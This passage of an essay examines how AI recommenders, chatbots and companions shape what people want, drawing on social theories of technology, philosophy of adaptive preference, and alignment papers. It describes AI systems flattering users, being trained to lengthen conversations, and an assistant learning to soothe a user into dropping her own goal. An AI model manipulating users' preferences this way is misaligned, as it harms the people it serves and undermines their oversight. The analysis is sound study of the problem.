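**Forming and measuring wants together** is the hardest of the five to find in the past. The politicians Schumpeter described might manufacture the public's will, but they had to wait for an election to find out whether they had succeeded. A recommender influences what people click on and uses those clicks to estimate what they like.

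Something similar could happen in politics. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, review systems that use language models to predict how people would rate political statements and then summarize what the group thinks. They stress that any such summary depends on its designers' choices, because no collective will exists apart from the procedures that represent it. They welcome these tools for helping people learn about each other's views but warn against using them to make binding decisions. If citizens also took political advice from the same models, a summary of their views would partly reflect the models' influence while appearing to be an independent check.

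### Does any one source now determine what people want?

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* comes closest to updating Galbraith. It argues that AI can enter "the preference-production process". For example, a platform might learn which emotions keep someone engaged, or make it psychologically difficult to leave. An AI agent might faithfully pursue the goal a user gave it while making her less and less able to reconsider that goal. In Galbraith's account, one department makes the goods and another pays for the advertising, whereas a single AI system can satisfy a want and strengthen it in the same conversation.

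The paper concludes that companies should never use engagement as their only measure of welfare, and that they should demand more independent evidence of a system's benefits the more power it has over people's preferences. This seems sensible, but the argument is conceptual and doesn't estimate how much power any existing system has. It shows that Hayek's exception is possible, but by itself it doesn't establish that anyone has met it.

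The experiments suggest that nobody has determined what people want. After years of Twitter's algorithm, users had not come to prefer the political tweets it chose, and ChatGPT's users quickly turned against the flattering update. If Hayek's test is whether any one source determines what people want, AI does not currently do so, and neither did advertising.

But that test is stricter than the argument about feedback requires. Influence well short of control can leave much of the public's original demand unmet, especially if the law changes slowly. Hayek was confident because rivals influence people in different directions and because people also follow the example of others. Both still happen in party politics, so the history of advertising and propaganda is a fairly good guide to what AI will do there. It is a much worse guide to AI companions, because their makers all profit from the same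 change in users, and those users may see less of people who live differently.

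## Does the social shaping of technology require preferences formed independently of it?

People can shape a technology even while it changes what they want, as they did with bicycles and cars. So the view that society shapes technology doesn't require preferences formed independently of it. But many people conclude from this view that society will steer AI toward good results, which follows only if at least part of what people want keeps coming from somewhere other than AI.

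### Penny-farthings and air tires

The best-known version of the social view is the social construction of technology. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, adapted it from the sociology of science, where the rule was to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. A sociologist who follows this rule can't explain why physicists accepted X-rays but rejected N-rays, which a French physicist wrongly reported in 1903, by saying that only X-rays exist. For machines, the rule means that a historian can't explain a design's success just by saying it was better, because people first had to agree on what "better" meant.

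Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s, the standard model was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, which had a front wheel up to five feet high. Athletic young men liked it partly because it was dangerous and let them show off. Women and older men thought it was unsafe, and a long skirt made it almost impossible to ride. They use the term *interpretative flexibility* for the way one object can mean different things to different people, with each meaning suggesting a different way to improve it. People who share one of these meanings form a *relevant social group*. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* gives four examples for the Ordinary: bicycle producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists.

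The arguments ended in *closure*, when people stopped treating the design as an open question. *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, describes two ways this can happen. In rhetorical closure, a company just tells people that it has solved the problem, such as by advertising a bicycle's safety features. The other way is to redefine the problem. John Dunlop promoted the air tire as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it because it was ugly and impractical, and racing cyclists didn't mind vibration. They accepted it when it turned out to be faster. After 1898, people took the air tire and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

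### Where the riders' wants came from

Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, describe this theory as an agency-centered approach, in which groups act on the meanings they give an object and their actions produce the design. The theory starts with groups that already want something and offers much less explanation of why they want it.

Some of the riders' wants were clearly older than the bicycle. Young men had already shown off on horses, and people already disliked breaking bones. Other wants depended on the bicycle, since nobody could want a faster one before bicycles existed. The theory also defines its groups by what they think of the object, so there could be no anti-cyclists without the bicycle. The bicycle therefore helped create the groups that later shaped it, but that is no reason to doubt that they shaped it.

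Cars changed people's preferences more. In a 1996 history of the car in rural America, Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch write that many farmers at first hated cars, which frightened horses and killed livestock. Some dug up roads or stretched wire across them. Within about two decades, many farmers had bought cars and were using them in ways the makers hadn't planned. They jacked up the back wheels and ran a belt from one to power a washing machine or a corn sheller, and other companies sold kits for this.

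These farmers had changed their minds about cars, but they still influenced what cars were for. They could do this because they judged the car by needs that came from farming, such as getting crops to market and doing less work by hand. It would have been different if owning a car had made them care less about their crops.

### What critics of the theory added

The political theorist Langdon Winner complained in 1993 that social constructivists study how a technology came about and ignore its later effects on people, including on how they see themselves and live together. Most preference shaping happens once people use the product every day, so a historian who stops at closure, when the design settles, would miss it.

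Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant, and what happens to people who never had a say. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a group counts as relevant when it explicitly gives the object a meaning. Suppose a teenager's best friend now spends every evening with a chatbot. AI companions have changed the teenager's life, but if the teenager never says anything about them, she doesn't belong to any relevant group. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* raises a similar doubt about these groups and questions whether the theory can deal with conflicts between them.

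Other researchers studied how designers imagine their users. The sociologist Steve Woolgar observed a company testing a new range of personal computers in the late 1980s and concluded that designers *configure* the user, meaning that they define who she is supposed to be and limit what she can do with the machine. Madeleine Akrich (1992) called the assumptions that designers build into an object its *script*. In one of her examples, the designers of a solar lighting kit for developing countries gave it fixed-length cables and nonstandard plugs so that users couldn't tamper with it, which also stopped them from adapting it to their homes.

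A script can limit what people do without changing what they want. For example, people who needed a longer cable for the lighting kit still needed one. An AI companion that greets everyone affectionately has a script that assumes its users want affection, but the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that people who didn't want affection at first may come to want it. Unlike the lighting kit, a chatbot can also adjust its script to each user's replies.

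In *How Users Matter* (2003), Nelly Oudshoorn and Trevor Pinch went further and treated users and technologies as shaping each other. Sheila Jasanoff's idea of *co-production* extends this to whole societies, in which people develop their knowledge and machines together with their laws, identities and ideas of a good life, so neither side comes first. AI has revived interest in such theories, and Nelson argues in *Field Theory* (2026) that social scientists need to give them renewed attention.

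If these writers are right, nobody's preferences form entirely apart from technology, so full independence is a poor test. But co-production, the idea that influence runs in both directions, doesn't distinguish a farmer who finds a new use for his car from a woman whose AI companion has made her stop wanting to see friends. To tell them apart, we would also need to know how strong each influence is and whether the change is good.

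### When the standards change too

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built their lives around it and changing it is hard. City governments could have restricted cars fairly easily in 1905, for example, but nobody then could have described the smog and traffic of 1955.

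Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, in *Ethics from Within* (2019), add that a technology can also change the values by which people judge it.

| | While the technology is new | Once people depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| What people know about its effects | Little | Much more |
| How easily they can change it | Easily | With difficulty |
| What standards they judge it by | Mostly ones they had before it | Partly ones they formed while using it |

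The last row makes the dilemma worse. A government could wait for good evidence, keep the technology easy to change, and still do nothing because voters no longer see the effects as harmful. The early stage also becomes more complicated, because nobody knows yet which standards people will use later.

Kudina and Verbeek studied how people gave privacy new meanings in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display that Google began selling to testers in 2013. They see studying such discussions as a modest way to anticipate moral change. They consider scenarios about future morals too speculative to rely on. They also think regulators give up on anticipating change when they treat a new technology as an experiment and adjust the rules as they go.

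The study suggests that people can start to rethink a value before a technology becomes common, but not that they rethink it in the technology's favor. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015, after much public hostility to its camera, and a clearer idea of privacy in public places may have helped people object. People who comment online also aren't typical, and someone can describe privacy in a new way without wanting more or less of it.

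The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra calls this wider process *technomoral change*. A standard example is the contraceptive pill. It separated sex from pregnancy much more reliably than earlier methods, which removed one practical reason for disapproving of sex before marriage, and many people's moral views changed. Most people who hold the newer views regard them as progress, although their great-grandparents might have called them corruption. That a technology changed people's standards doesn't show that anything went wrong, but it does make the pill's popularity today weak evidence against the great-grandparents, because their descendants judge the pill by standards it helped to form.

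### What the normal-technology view relies on

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will act to determine its own future. Their reason, given in a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that the effects of powerful technologies emerge from how people interact with them, so nobody can predict those effects from the technology alone. Companies have to turn a new AI capability into products, and people and organizations have to learn to use them. Someone can intervene at each of these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a very weak claim and say many readers find it almost tautological.

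This much can be true even if AI shapes people's preferences. Narayanan and Kapoor even mention the spread of AI companions, and some of the harm from flattering models, as effects that surprised most observers. But their view is comforting only if people will use their opportunities to intervene well. They support this further claim by pointing to markets, regulation and resilience.

They expect market forces to do the most to keep AI under human control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their evidence is that among self-driving car companies, Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, prospered, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its license and shut down. Where markets fail, they expect regulation to succeed, as it did with American meatpackers, mines and steamboat companies, which competed by neglecting safety until the law made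 them pay for unsafe practices.

In all these industries, people continued to recognize the harm. Contaminated meat and crashes hurt people without changing their view that these things were bad. These cases therefore show that institutions can correct harms that leave people's standards unchanged, whereas the harm in preference shaping is that it changes those standards.

Social media is a closer comparison, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it went less well. Market forces arguably failed to align companies' revenue with the public good, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to the difficulty of proving that a feed caused a particular harm, and they expect some uses of AI to have the same problem. Better evidence would help, but even with proof that AI companions make people less interested in their friends, some users might say they are happy with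 the change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's third support is *resilience*, the capacity of a society to withstand and adapt to harm. They see it as a way for governments to cope with effects nobody can foresee, so it partly answers the Collingridge dilemma. The definition they borrow describes a system that changes while keeping its core values and functions. That works well for a cyberattack, which everyone notices, but if the core values are drifting, people may not realize there is anything to protect.

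The history of the car gives Narayanan and Kapoor some better evidence. They point out that in the early decades, people didn't hold manufacturers responsible for safety at all. After half a century of living with cars, people had become harder to satisfy and did hold manufacturers responsible. So people can learn what to demand from a technology through long exposure to it.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience requires only ordinary policymaking, not emergency powers or limits on which models companies may release. But they admit that the United States is bad at ordinary policymaking, after decades in which more and more people gained the power to block decisions. The essay is about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but slow legislation also makes preference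 shaping worse, as the thermostat model showed. So their confidence that institutions could manage AI depends on governments doing their jobs considerably better.

### AI beside markets and elections

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, share much of this outlook, but they compare AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity. They build on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, in which Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are best understood as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, rather than as intelligent agents. In a post, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell remarks that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for sweeping social consequences but, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what these might be.

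On Farrell and Shalizi's account, each of these social technologies works by simplifying. A price, a census category and an opinion poll all reduce a complicated society to a summary people can act on. They call this summary a *coarse-graining*. It always leaves something out, and the omissions benefit some groups and harm others.

The comparison matters for feedback because markets and elections, unlike electricity, carry information about what people want, and AI increasingly does too. A recommender builds a simplified profile of a user and shows her whatever fits it, and she may gradually come to see herself as the profile describes her. Farrell and Shalizi note that these feedback loops run at different speeds. Companies can cheaply update the models behind feeds and advertisements, so those models can closely track a user's changing tastes. The largest language models cost so much to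 train that companies update them much less often.

Farrell and Shalizi also discuss the grain trade in 19th-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators, who bought and stored the grain, mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell all of it at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated, but found it hard to mobilize against a system that looked technical and was difficult to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble describing what AI does to them. The farmers still wanted a fair price, and people whose wants had changed as well would presumably find it even harder to object.

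AI could also keep complaints from reaching the government. Officials who receive thousands of public comments might have a language model summarize them. Such models are good at finding common themes but poor at picking out rare or unexpected points. If only a few people notice a new kind of harm and describe it in unfamiliar terms, the summary could easily leave out their comments. Feedback would fail even though these people still wanted the right thing and had said so.

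Farrell and Shalizi tentatively predict that governments that rely on AI will prove harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear, and that people will fight over the results. This prediction is far from determinist, but it isn't reassuring either.

### How much independence is enough?

If social shaping required wants that owed nothing to the technology, the farmers who used their cars to power machinery would not have shaped the car, because they had already come to like it. This standard also conflicts with Hayek's observation that people learn nearly all their wants from others. Probably no widely used technology has ever met it, so we can't use it to tell whether AI is different.

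The opposite answer is that social shaping requires no independent preferences, because it only describes how technology changes, not whether the result is good. Pinch and Bijker's theory fits this answer well. If companies advertised AI companions as the solution to loneliness, that would be rhetorical closure. If people then gradually came to see loneliness as having nobody to talk to at night, which a chatbot can fix, rather than as having few friends, that would be closure by redefining the problem, as with the air tire. A historian could describe both changes in the theory's terms without saying whether anyone was better off.

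Even the descriptive thesis that society shapes technology requires somebody's wants to come partly from something other than the technology. If a technology completely determined what everyone wanted, and those wants completely determined its next version, the technology would in effect determine its own development, which is technological determinism. But the independent wants could be those of a few executives and investors, so the descriptive thesis could be true even if users had no independence at all.

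The reassuring conclusion needs more than that. It assumes that ordinary users and voters can push AI in a better direction, so at least some of their wants have to come from outside it. Partial independence can be enough for this, as another variation on the thermostat model shows. Suppose the level of regulation people prefer is a blend of two things:

$$P^*_t = (1-s)E + sP_t$$

Here $E$ is the level they would prefer because of other influences in their lives, $P_t$ is the level they actually have, and $s$ is the weight of what they have got used to. The public's signal for more regulation is then

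$$R_t = (1-s)(E-P_t)$$

The table assumes that $E$ is 8, regulation starts at 3, and lawmakers close 20% of the gap between preferred and actual regulation each year.

| Weight of what people are used to | Signal at the start | Regulation after 10 years | Years to get halfway from 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 6.3 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 3.9 | 34 |
| 100% | 0 | 3 | Never |

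Unless adaptation is complete, it only delays correction, because people ask for a little more each time regulation improves. In the earlier version of the model, an industry permanently lowered what people wanted, and the law stopped well short of 8. Here $E$ stays at 8 and keeps pulling people's wants back up. In the long run, then, correction depends mostly on whether something outside the technology keeps renewing people's independent wants. The delay can still be serious. In the 90% row, a whole generation would grow up before regulation got halfway.

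**Preferences formed before a technology arrived** are the least secure source of independence. An adult who remembers life before AI companions can compare life with and without them, but she can't pass that memory on to a child who has used them since the age of eight. If memory were the only safeguard, it would be lost when the adults who remember died.

**Wants formed outside a technology** last longer, because daily life keeps producing them. Farmers' work kept giving them reasons to value some features of a car and not others. Similarly, people who use AI companions still get tired, fall ill, raise children and need neighbors' help moving furniture. They can learn from these experiences what a chatbot lacks, unless AI takes over more and more of these situations.

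New rival influences keep appearing as long as somebody has a reason to oppose the product. Rival makers of AI companions have no reason to oppose AI companions in general, so the opposition has to come from groups such as parents, churches and sports clubs, which usually have less money to spend on it.

### Is the argument about preference shaping itself determinist?

Jedlička calls scenarios of gradual harm from AI deterministic, and a defender of the social view could say the same of the argument about preference shaping. The charge is fair against versions in which AI changes people's wants whatever anyone does. In most versions, though, the change depends on what companies choose to train their systems to maximize. OpenAI, for instance, chose to reward ChatGPT for thumbs-up ratings. Legislators could require companies to penalize shifts in users' preferences, as Carroll and colleagues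 did in simulations, or forbid some training targets.

The version by Kulveit and colleagues comes closer to determinism, because competition would drive the change whatever any one company decided. But this is mostly a claim about markets, and laws can change which products succeed. Steamboat owners also faced competitors who cut corners, until regulation made doing so expensive.

The argument becomes determinist if we add that such laws will never pass because the voters who would have demanded them now want the product as it is. People would then approve of the technology because of wants it had formed in them, and nothing outside this process would interrupt it. This case is the bottom row of the model's table, where what people are used to has a weight of 100%.

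The evidence so far doesn't show that any AI product has reached that point, since users of both Twitter and ChatGPT kept objecting to some of what they were given. The weaker argument that AI makes people ask for less correction than they otherwise would doesn't depend on determinism. Companies and legislators would still be responsible for how large that effect becomes, and they have the most freedom to limit it while the products are new and most voters haven't formed a view of them.

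## When should a preference that AI has changed still count?

Outside influence alone shouldn't disqualify a preference. If it did, nobody's vote would count, and we would have to treat the arguments that turned most people against slavery as corruption. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. These tests give different answers for the 15 voters who changed sides on AI companions, and the choice of test can reverse the result.

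None of the tests is reliable enough to justify ignoring anyone's vote. But a preference that should count fully in an election can still be poor evidence that a product is good for people, and much of the argument about feedback depends only on that.

### Why the 15 changed sides

The opening example left open why 15 opponents came to support leaving AI companions for teenagers unregulated. Suppose they had five different histories.

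| Group | Voters | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 4 | They read studies, watched their own teenagers and decided that the early fears were exaggerated |
| Reconsiderers | 3 | They used to think teenagers should have no say in such matters, until long arguments with their children persuaded them that this was unfair |
| Fond users | 5 | They grew attached to a companion whose maker had trained it to lengthen conversations, and now care more about easy access than about protection |
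| Resigned users | 2 | Their friends stopped going out, and they decided that evenings with friends had never been worth protecting |
| Regretful user | 1 | She feels unable to do without her companion, votes to keep access easy and wishes she didn't feel this way |

The learners are the easy case because they may have changed only their beliefs. Philosophers have discussed the case of the resigned users most.

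### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called the result an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to the options a person has. If justice means giving people what they want, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. People who adapt completely will be content with any policy, so a government learns nothing by asking them what they want.

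Elster objected to only some of the ways people learn to live with less. A Buddhist who works at wanting fewer things plans the change, whereas the fox changes without noticing. Elster also suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning: give people the lost option back. If their friends started going out again and the two resigned users happily joined them, the users had probably only adapted.

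The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum found the same pattern among very poor people. Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region. (These are beliefs about health rather than preferences, but a government that relied on them would make the same mistake.) Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades while men moved up to better-paid work. Jayamma seemed to accept this as the way things were.

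Both writers wanted to judge societies by what people are able to do and be, rather than how satisfied they are. Nussbaum's list of these capabilities includes the ability to live with and care about other people. By that standard, an AI companion does harm if it leaves users unable to keep up friendships, even if they are content. A user who could see her friends but prefers not to has lost none of these capabilities.

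Other philosophers think this view gives too little weight to what people say they want. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that adapting is often sensible, because it lets people pursue things they can actually get. A climber who injures her spine and comes to love chess has adapted too, and nobody would tell her that her love of chess doesn't count. Bruckner thought a preference like hers counts if she would endorse it on reflection, though he left open how much reflection that takes. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warned against treating deprived women as if they had no judgment of their own. A woman who eats last to keep the goodwill of her husband's family may want more food but be making the best bargain available to her. Khader thought outsiders should question preferences that conflict with basic well-being, but by talking with the people who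 hold them.

Adaptive preferences, which form when people lower their hopes because something is out of reach, cover only a small part of the worry about AI. The five fond users instead got a new option and came to love it, which is closer to what happens when someone discovers opera.

### The earlier self or the later self

Perhaps a change is acceptable if the person would have approved of it beforehand. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He expects his ideals to fade and regards his older self as almost a different person. So he signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to.

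Only the four learners pass this test, since even as opponents they would have wanted to follow good evidence. The fond users' earlier selves would have been appalled by the change, and so would the reconsiderers' earlier selves, who thought teenagers should have no say. A slaveholder who became an abolitionist would fail for the same reason, so the test rules out moral progress as well as corruption.

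The earlier self may also not know enough to judge. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they couldn't have known in advance and change what they care about. If living with an AI companion is like that, someone who has never done it can't say what it would be worth to her.

Another option is to let the later self decide. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards by their own judgment. Under this test, all of the 15 count except the regretful user. But the test is easiest to pass for whoever is best at changing people. A company that made its users fonder of the product would also make them happier about having been changed.

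Richard Pettigrew suggested requiring approval both before and after the nudge. This test blocks manipulators, but it brings back the problem with moral progress, and only the learners pass it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he had proposed that people deciding about their own lives compromise by taking a weighted average of what their different selves value.

Suppose the preferences of the woman who keeps renewing her companion subscription really did change, so that an evening with the chatbot went from 6 points to 12, against 10 for friends. If her earlier self has weight $w$, the chatbot is the better choice when

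$$6w + 12(1-w) > 10$$

which means that $w$ must be below one third. The calculation assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which many philosophers doubt. It also leaves someone to choose $w$. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may keep abandoning her own plans.

### A better-informed self

Both selves might be ignorant or confused, so a third idea is to ask what the person would want if she knew everything relevant. Some versions set a very high standard. Roderick Firth's 1952 "ideal observer", for example, had to be omniscient.

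The learners and reconsiderers pass, assuming their evidence and arguments were good. The resigned users fail because they have misremembered what their friendships were worth, and the regretful user fails because she already disapproves of her own preference. Whether the fond users pass depends on what "everything relevant" includes. They might read every study of AI companions, learn exactly how the company trained theirs, and still want easy access, because their tastes have changed and they have no false beliefs to correct. But if "everything relevant" includes vividly feeling what a life full of friends is like, they might want that life back.

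Facts alone can't settle which version is right. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who "launders" preferences by correcting for bias or ignorance has to bring in outside judgments about what a good life involves. A further difficulty, which David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised in the 1990s, is that a person may be unable to appreciate two very different lives at once, because living one changes how the other feels.

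### How the change happened

John Christman focused on how a desire formed rather than on the desire that resulted. In work from the early 1990s, he argued that a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process. Her reflection has to be reasonably clear-headed and free of self-deception. Some philosophers frame the point as one about covert influence, which works only because the person doesn't notice it.

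This fits many ordinary judgments. The people who reconsidered knew they were arguing and could have walked away. Suppose the fond users would have objected at the time if they had seen the company choosing replies to keep them talking. Then their preference fails, even though they are happy with it now, which leaves seven of the 15 that count.

How a preference formed is also an imperfect guide to whether it should count. Many adults love the piano because their parents made them practice, even though they resisted at the time. The test also relies on a person's ability to reflect, which the technology may have changed. If an AI companion has gradually taught someone that being understood by a machine is what matters, she may look back on the process and find nothing to resist.

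### The vote under each test

Officials could change a disqualified ballot back to the voter's old position or leave it out of the count. The table shows both results, with votes for the proposal first.

| Test | Converts who count | Old votes restored | Ballots left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 15 | 55–45, passes | 55–45, passes |
| Earlier self approves | 4 | 44–56, fails | 44–45, fails |
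| Later self approves | 14 | 54–46, passes | 54–45, passes |
| Informed self approves, given the facts | 12 | 52–48, passes | 52–45, passes |
| Informed self approves, with vivid experience of both lives | 7 | 47–53, fails | 47–45, passes |
| Person wouldn't have resisted the process | 7 | 47–53, fails | 47–45, passes |

The result in the last two rows depends on how the disqualified ballots are treated, which none of the tests specifies. The numbers are invented, but the disagreement doesn't depend on unusual voters. It comes mostly from the five fond users, who are well informed and content, but whose preference a company produced for its own benefit.

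### Eight objectives for an assistant

Designers have to answer this question in order to give software something to maximize. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, beginning with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries about health pleases her more than nagging does. Alice is then content with a change that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

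Their second example, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it, which is scored as −10 points for every step he remains one.

The paper calculates the best policy under each objective for Derek but not for Alice, so her column applies the same definitions informally.

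| Objective | Whose scores count | What happens to Alice | What happens to Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Soothes her worries and orders fast food | Leaves him alone | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Soothes her worries and orders fast food | Pushes him to write until the last step, then stops | Ignores every earlier objection |
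| Initial reward | The person at the start | Refuses fast food forever | Pushes him to write | Locks in old wants |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Keeps to the diet for as long as she would have wanted it anyway | Pushes him to write | Can't improve on the no-AI baseline, and still allows harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their wants develop | Helps only in ways that leave her wants unaffected | Leaves him alone | Tends toward doing nothing |
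| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Orders whatever she asks for now | Pushes him to write | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | One self the designer picks | Depends on which Alice the designer picks | Pushes him if the designer picks the ambitious Derek | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Acts only if no possible Alice would prefer inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

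The policy under final reward looks odd, but it makes sense as a way to get a high score. Once the pushing stops, Derek becomes ambitious again, and he rates all those years of poetry by his ambitious preferences.

Initial reward can serve people badly, even though it seems safest because a system that serves only the original preferences has no obvious reason to change them. Derek's original preference is for a life that will change him, so serving it makes him miserable. The system can also resist change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every year might not help, because by then he may have come to want more of the same.

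The last objective in the table formalizes the idea that every self should agree. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ has this property if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the total score that the person in cognitive state $\theta$ would expect to give, and $\pi_{noop}$ is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that no other passing policy beats for one version of the person without doing worse for another. It allows a system to change people, provided that no version of them would prefer that it had done nothing.

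This strict standard stops the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it also stops the personal trainer from getting Diana off the couch, because Diana objects when she is tired. In the paper's five worked examples, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoided all behavior that Carroll and colleagues judged clearly undesirable, almost entirely by choosing inaction.

A better formula won't solve the problem, because Bob's and Diana's scores are identical. Anyone who wants to protect him and encourage her needs to know something about the two changes that the scores don't capture. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since friends and teachers often help people through change without a theory of how to do it.

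Current products are also in use without a settled answer to this question. Carroll and colleagues liken most deployed recommenders to the myopic objective, and the standard training of chatbots on human ratings to either the myopic or the final objective, depending on what counts as a step.

### Newer proposals

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that developers have a duty to build systems that neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The duty not to prevent legitimate changes rules out both doing nothing as a general answer and freezing people's values as they are.

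Ammann judges whether a change in preference is legitimate by the process behind it, especially by how far the person directs that process and whether they can slow it down or stop it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and coercion to make its members love jazz. The third gets jazz videos from a recommender system and becomes obsessed, which Ammann considers neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

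The fond users most resemble the third person. They could have canceled at any time, but the companion changed whether they wanted to. Being able to stop is better protection against a cult than against a product that people gradually come to love. A change also doesn't have to be reversible to be good, since parents can't go back to being childless.

*Constructive Alignment* combines several tests. A system should maximize a person's well-being only within five limits:

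- It shouldn't set her short-term wants against her deeper values.
- She should endorse the outcome at the end.
- It should change her preferences only so far and so fast.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit is the later self's approval again, which the fond users give. The third is meant to catch what the second misses. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the gap at time $t$ between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and those she would have under some baseline. The paper requires that

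$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{max}$$

where $B$ is a total budget for influence and $\delta_{max}$ is meant to limit its speed. As written, the second condition actually limits the size of the gap, however slowly it opened. The first has a stranger consequence, because a lasting change uses up more of the budget every month. Suppose a math tutor gives a student a permanent interest in the subject, worth 5 points on some scale. That exhausts a budget of 150 in 30 months, even if the lessons ended after the first. A companion that makes someone 5 points less interested in her friends uses exactly as much.

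The paper proposes varying the baseline. An AI tutor, for instance, might be compared with a human one, so that ordinary learning doesn't count against the budget. The paper also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose life is already heading toward addiction or violence. This is reasonable, but whoever sets the baseline decides which changes are suspicious. The paper leaves open both the choice of baseline and the size of the budget.

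Edelman and colleagues think the problem starts with preferences themselves, because a ranking of options shows what someone wants but not why. We can't use it to tell a value from an addiction, or the rejection of slavery from a change in fashion. They propose "thick" models that also record people's reasons. One value can then count as an improvement on another if it corrects an error or omission, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to.

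In a trial of this approach, a chatbot asked people how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. People often began with slogans. When the chatbot asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice, one kind of answer changed from quoting the Bible to helping her consult mentors with more life experience. Participants also judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

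This approach handles the 15 voters better than most other approaches do. A reconsiderer can say that she still wants to protect teenagers but had overlooked their right to be heard, which adds to her old view. A fond user who now cares less about protection has dropped part of her old view without explaining why. But she could learn to give a better explanation, and her AI companion would help her write one. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to tell whether an AI is giving real moral help or subtly manipulating someone. In their example, a chatbot conducts the interviews.

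### Some changes are just noise

All these tests assume that the voter's preference really changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how steady people's moral judgments are when nobody is trying to influence them. In the study, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They made 60 such choices a session, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

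Noise of this size could produce a small shift that looks like persuasion. If 20% of the 100 voters switched sides at random, 12 of the 60 opponents and 8 of the 40 supporters would switch, and the proposal would gain 4 votes. At 6%, it would gain about 1. Random switching helps the smaller side because the larger side has more people to lose. Random switching couldn't explain a net gain of 15, and people may do less of it on a familiar political question than on questions about hypothetical kidney patients. But a researcher who attributed every switch to AI would exaggerate its effect.

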